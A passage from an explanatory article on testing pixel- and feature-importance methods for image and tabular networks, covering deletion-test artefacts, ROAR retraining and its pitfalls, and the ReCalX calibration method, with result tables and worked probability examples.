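| SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the slopes before averaging | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
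| Random order | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Only the ranges for the two SmoothGrad methods overlap, so artefacts don't prevent a meaningful ranking here. By this estimate, artefacts account for at most 6% of the loss for SmoothGrad and up to 37% for the random order.

The weakest assumption is that a mask causes equally strong artefacts when moved to another image. The original mask puts its artificial edges on or near the object, where they may disrupt the network's output more than elsewhere. In that case, artefacts could contribute more than the calculated limit.

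### Training a new network after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed retraining networks to avoid testing them on unfamiliar inputs. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they deleted the supposedly important pixels from both the training and the test images, then trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. They trained five networks for each combination of ranking method and share of deleted pixels.

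Several popular methods did poorly. Deleting the pixels chosen by slopes, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation harmed the new networks no more than deleting random pixels. Squared SmoothGrad and the similar VarGrad did far better than random.

But a retrained network may use different variables from the original, just as x3 could replace x1 in samples A to D of the example network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original network very likely used the deleted inputs, but that if it doesn't drop, other inputs may just contain the same information.

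One of their simulations shows how the two standards can give different results. Only four of its 16 variables carry information about the correct answer, but all 16 contain the same random disturbance in different proportions. They deleted the 12 uninformative variables first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original linear model quickly became less accurate, whereas retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

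Hooker, Erhan and colleagues count this as a success for retraining, and by the data standard it is. However, the original model did use the 12 variables. It can estimate the size of the shared disturbance from them and subtract it from the four informative variables. The retrained models could cancel the disturbance using the four informative variables alone. The rapid fall in the original model's accuracy therefore reflected its use of the 12 variables.

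ROAR also gives better scores for deleting some shapes than others. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this on photographs of birds. Networks retrained on images with half the pixels deleted at random reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the deleted half was a randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network. Deleting scattered pixels lowers accuracy less because their neighbours contain much of the same information.

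Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps produced by existing methods. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons by lowering the retrained networks' accuracy. A filter that replaces each value with the highest one nearby improved the score in 74. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to delete whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area.

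A compromise is to train the network on perturbed images from the start, alongside the usual ones, then explain and test that same network. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) found that the output fell more slowly in deletion tests after such training, as expected if the training reduces artefacts. The results don't describe a network trained without perturbed images.

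### Correcting the probabilities instead

Adjusting only the network's confidence avoids retraining. When a calibrated network gives answers a probability of 80%, 80% of them are right. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that networks are often badly calibrated on perturbed inputs. A change in output may then reflect misplaced confidence rather than a real change in how likely the answer is to be right.

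A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For two classes,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

With log-odds z = 3, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.818 but doesn't change the most likely class. Analysts usually fit one temperature on unperturbed data. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, groups perturbed inputs by the share of variables replaced and fits a separate temperature for each group. For each group, they used 10 perturbed versions of each of 200 validation samples, or 2,000 inputs.

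The table shows the largest calibration error across all perturbation strengths. An error of zero means perfect calibration. The perturbation replaces values with the mean in the first two rows and parts of images with zeros in the last two.

| Network and data | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, electricity data | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
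| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

A single temperature made the error worse in three of these four cases. ReCalX reduced the largest error by 6.9% to 92.3% across eight combinations of network and tabular dataset, and by more than 80% in every image test. It also made explanations more stable when the images changed slightly. For the image network DenseNet121, a measure of this instability fell from 1.465 to 1.125 with a common version of SHAP.

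To check whether the rankings had improved, Decker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked variables and retrained the model. On the electricity data, deleting ReCalX's top three variables increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking's top three. This suggests that ReCalX was better by the data standard, which is how well a ranking finds variables useful for prediction.

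The theory gives less support for explanations of single predictions. Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far miscalibration can distort them, but at 95% confidence one term alone is 4.9. The squared difference between two Shapley values for a probability cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative at that confidence level.

ReCalX can also do worse by the network standard. Suppose a network ignores a variable, so replacing it leaves the log-odds at 3. If the temperature is 1 for the base sample and 2 for the synthetic input, the reported probability still falls from 0.953 to 0.818. Using the same temperature for both inputs would remove this false effect but might leave at least one of the probabilities poorly calibrated.
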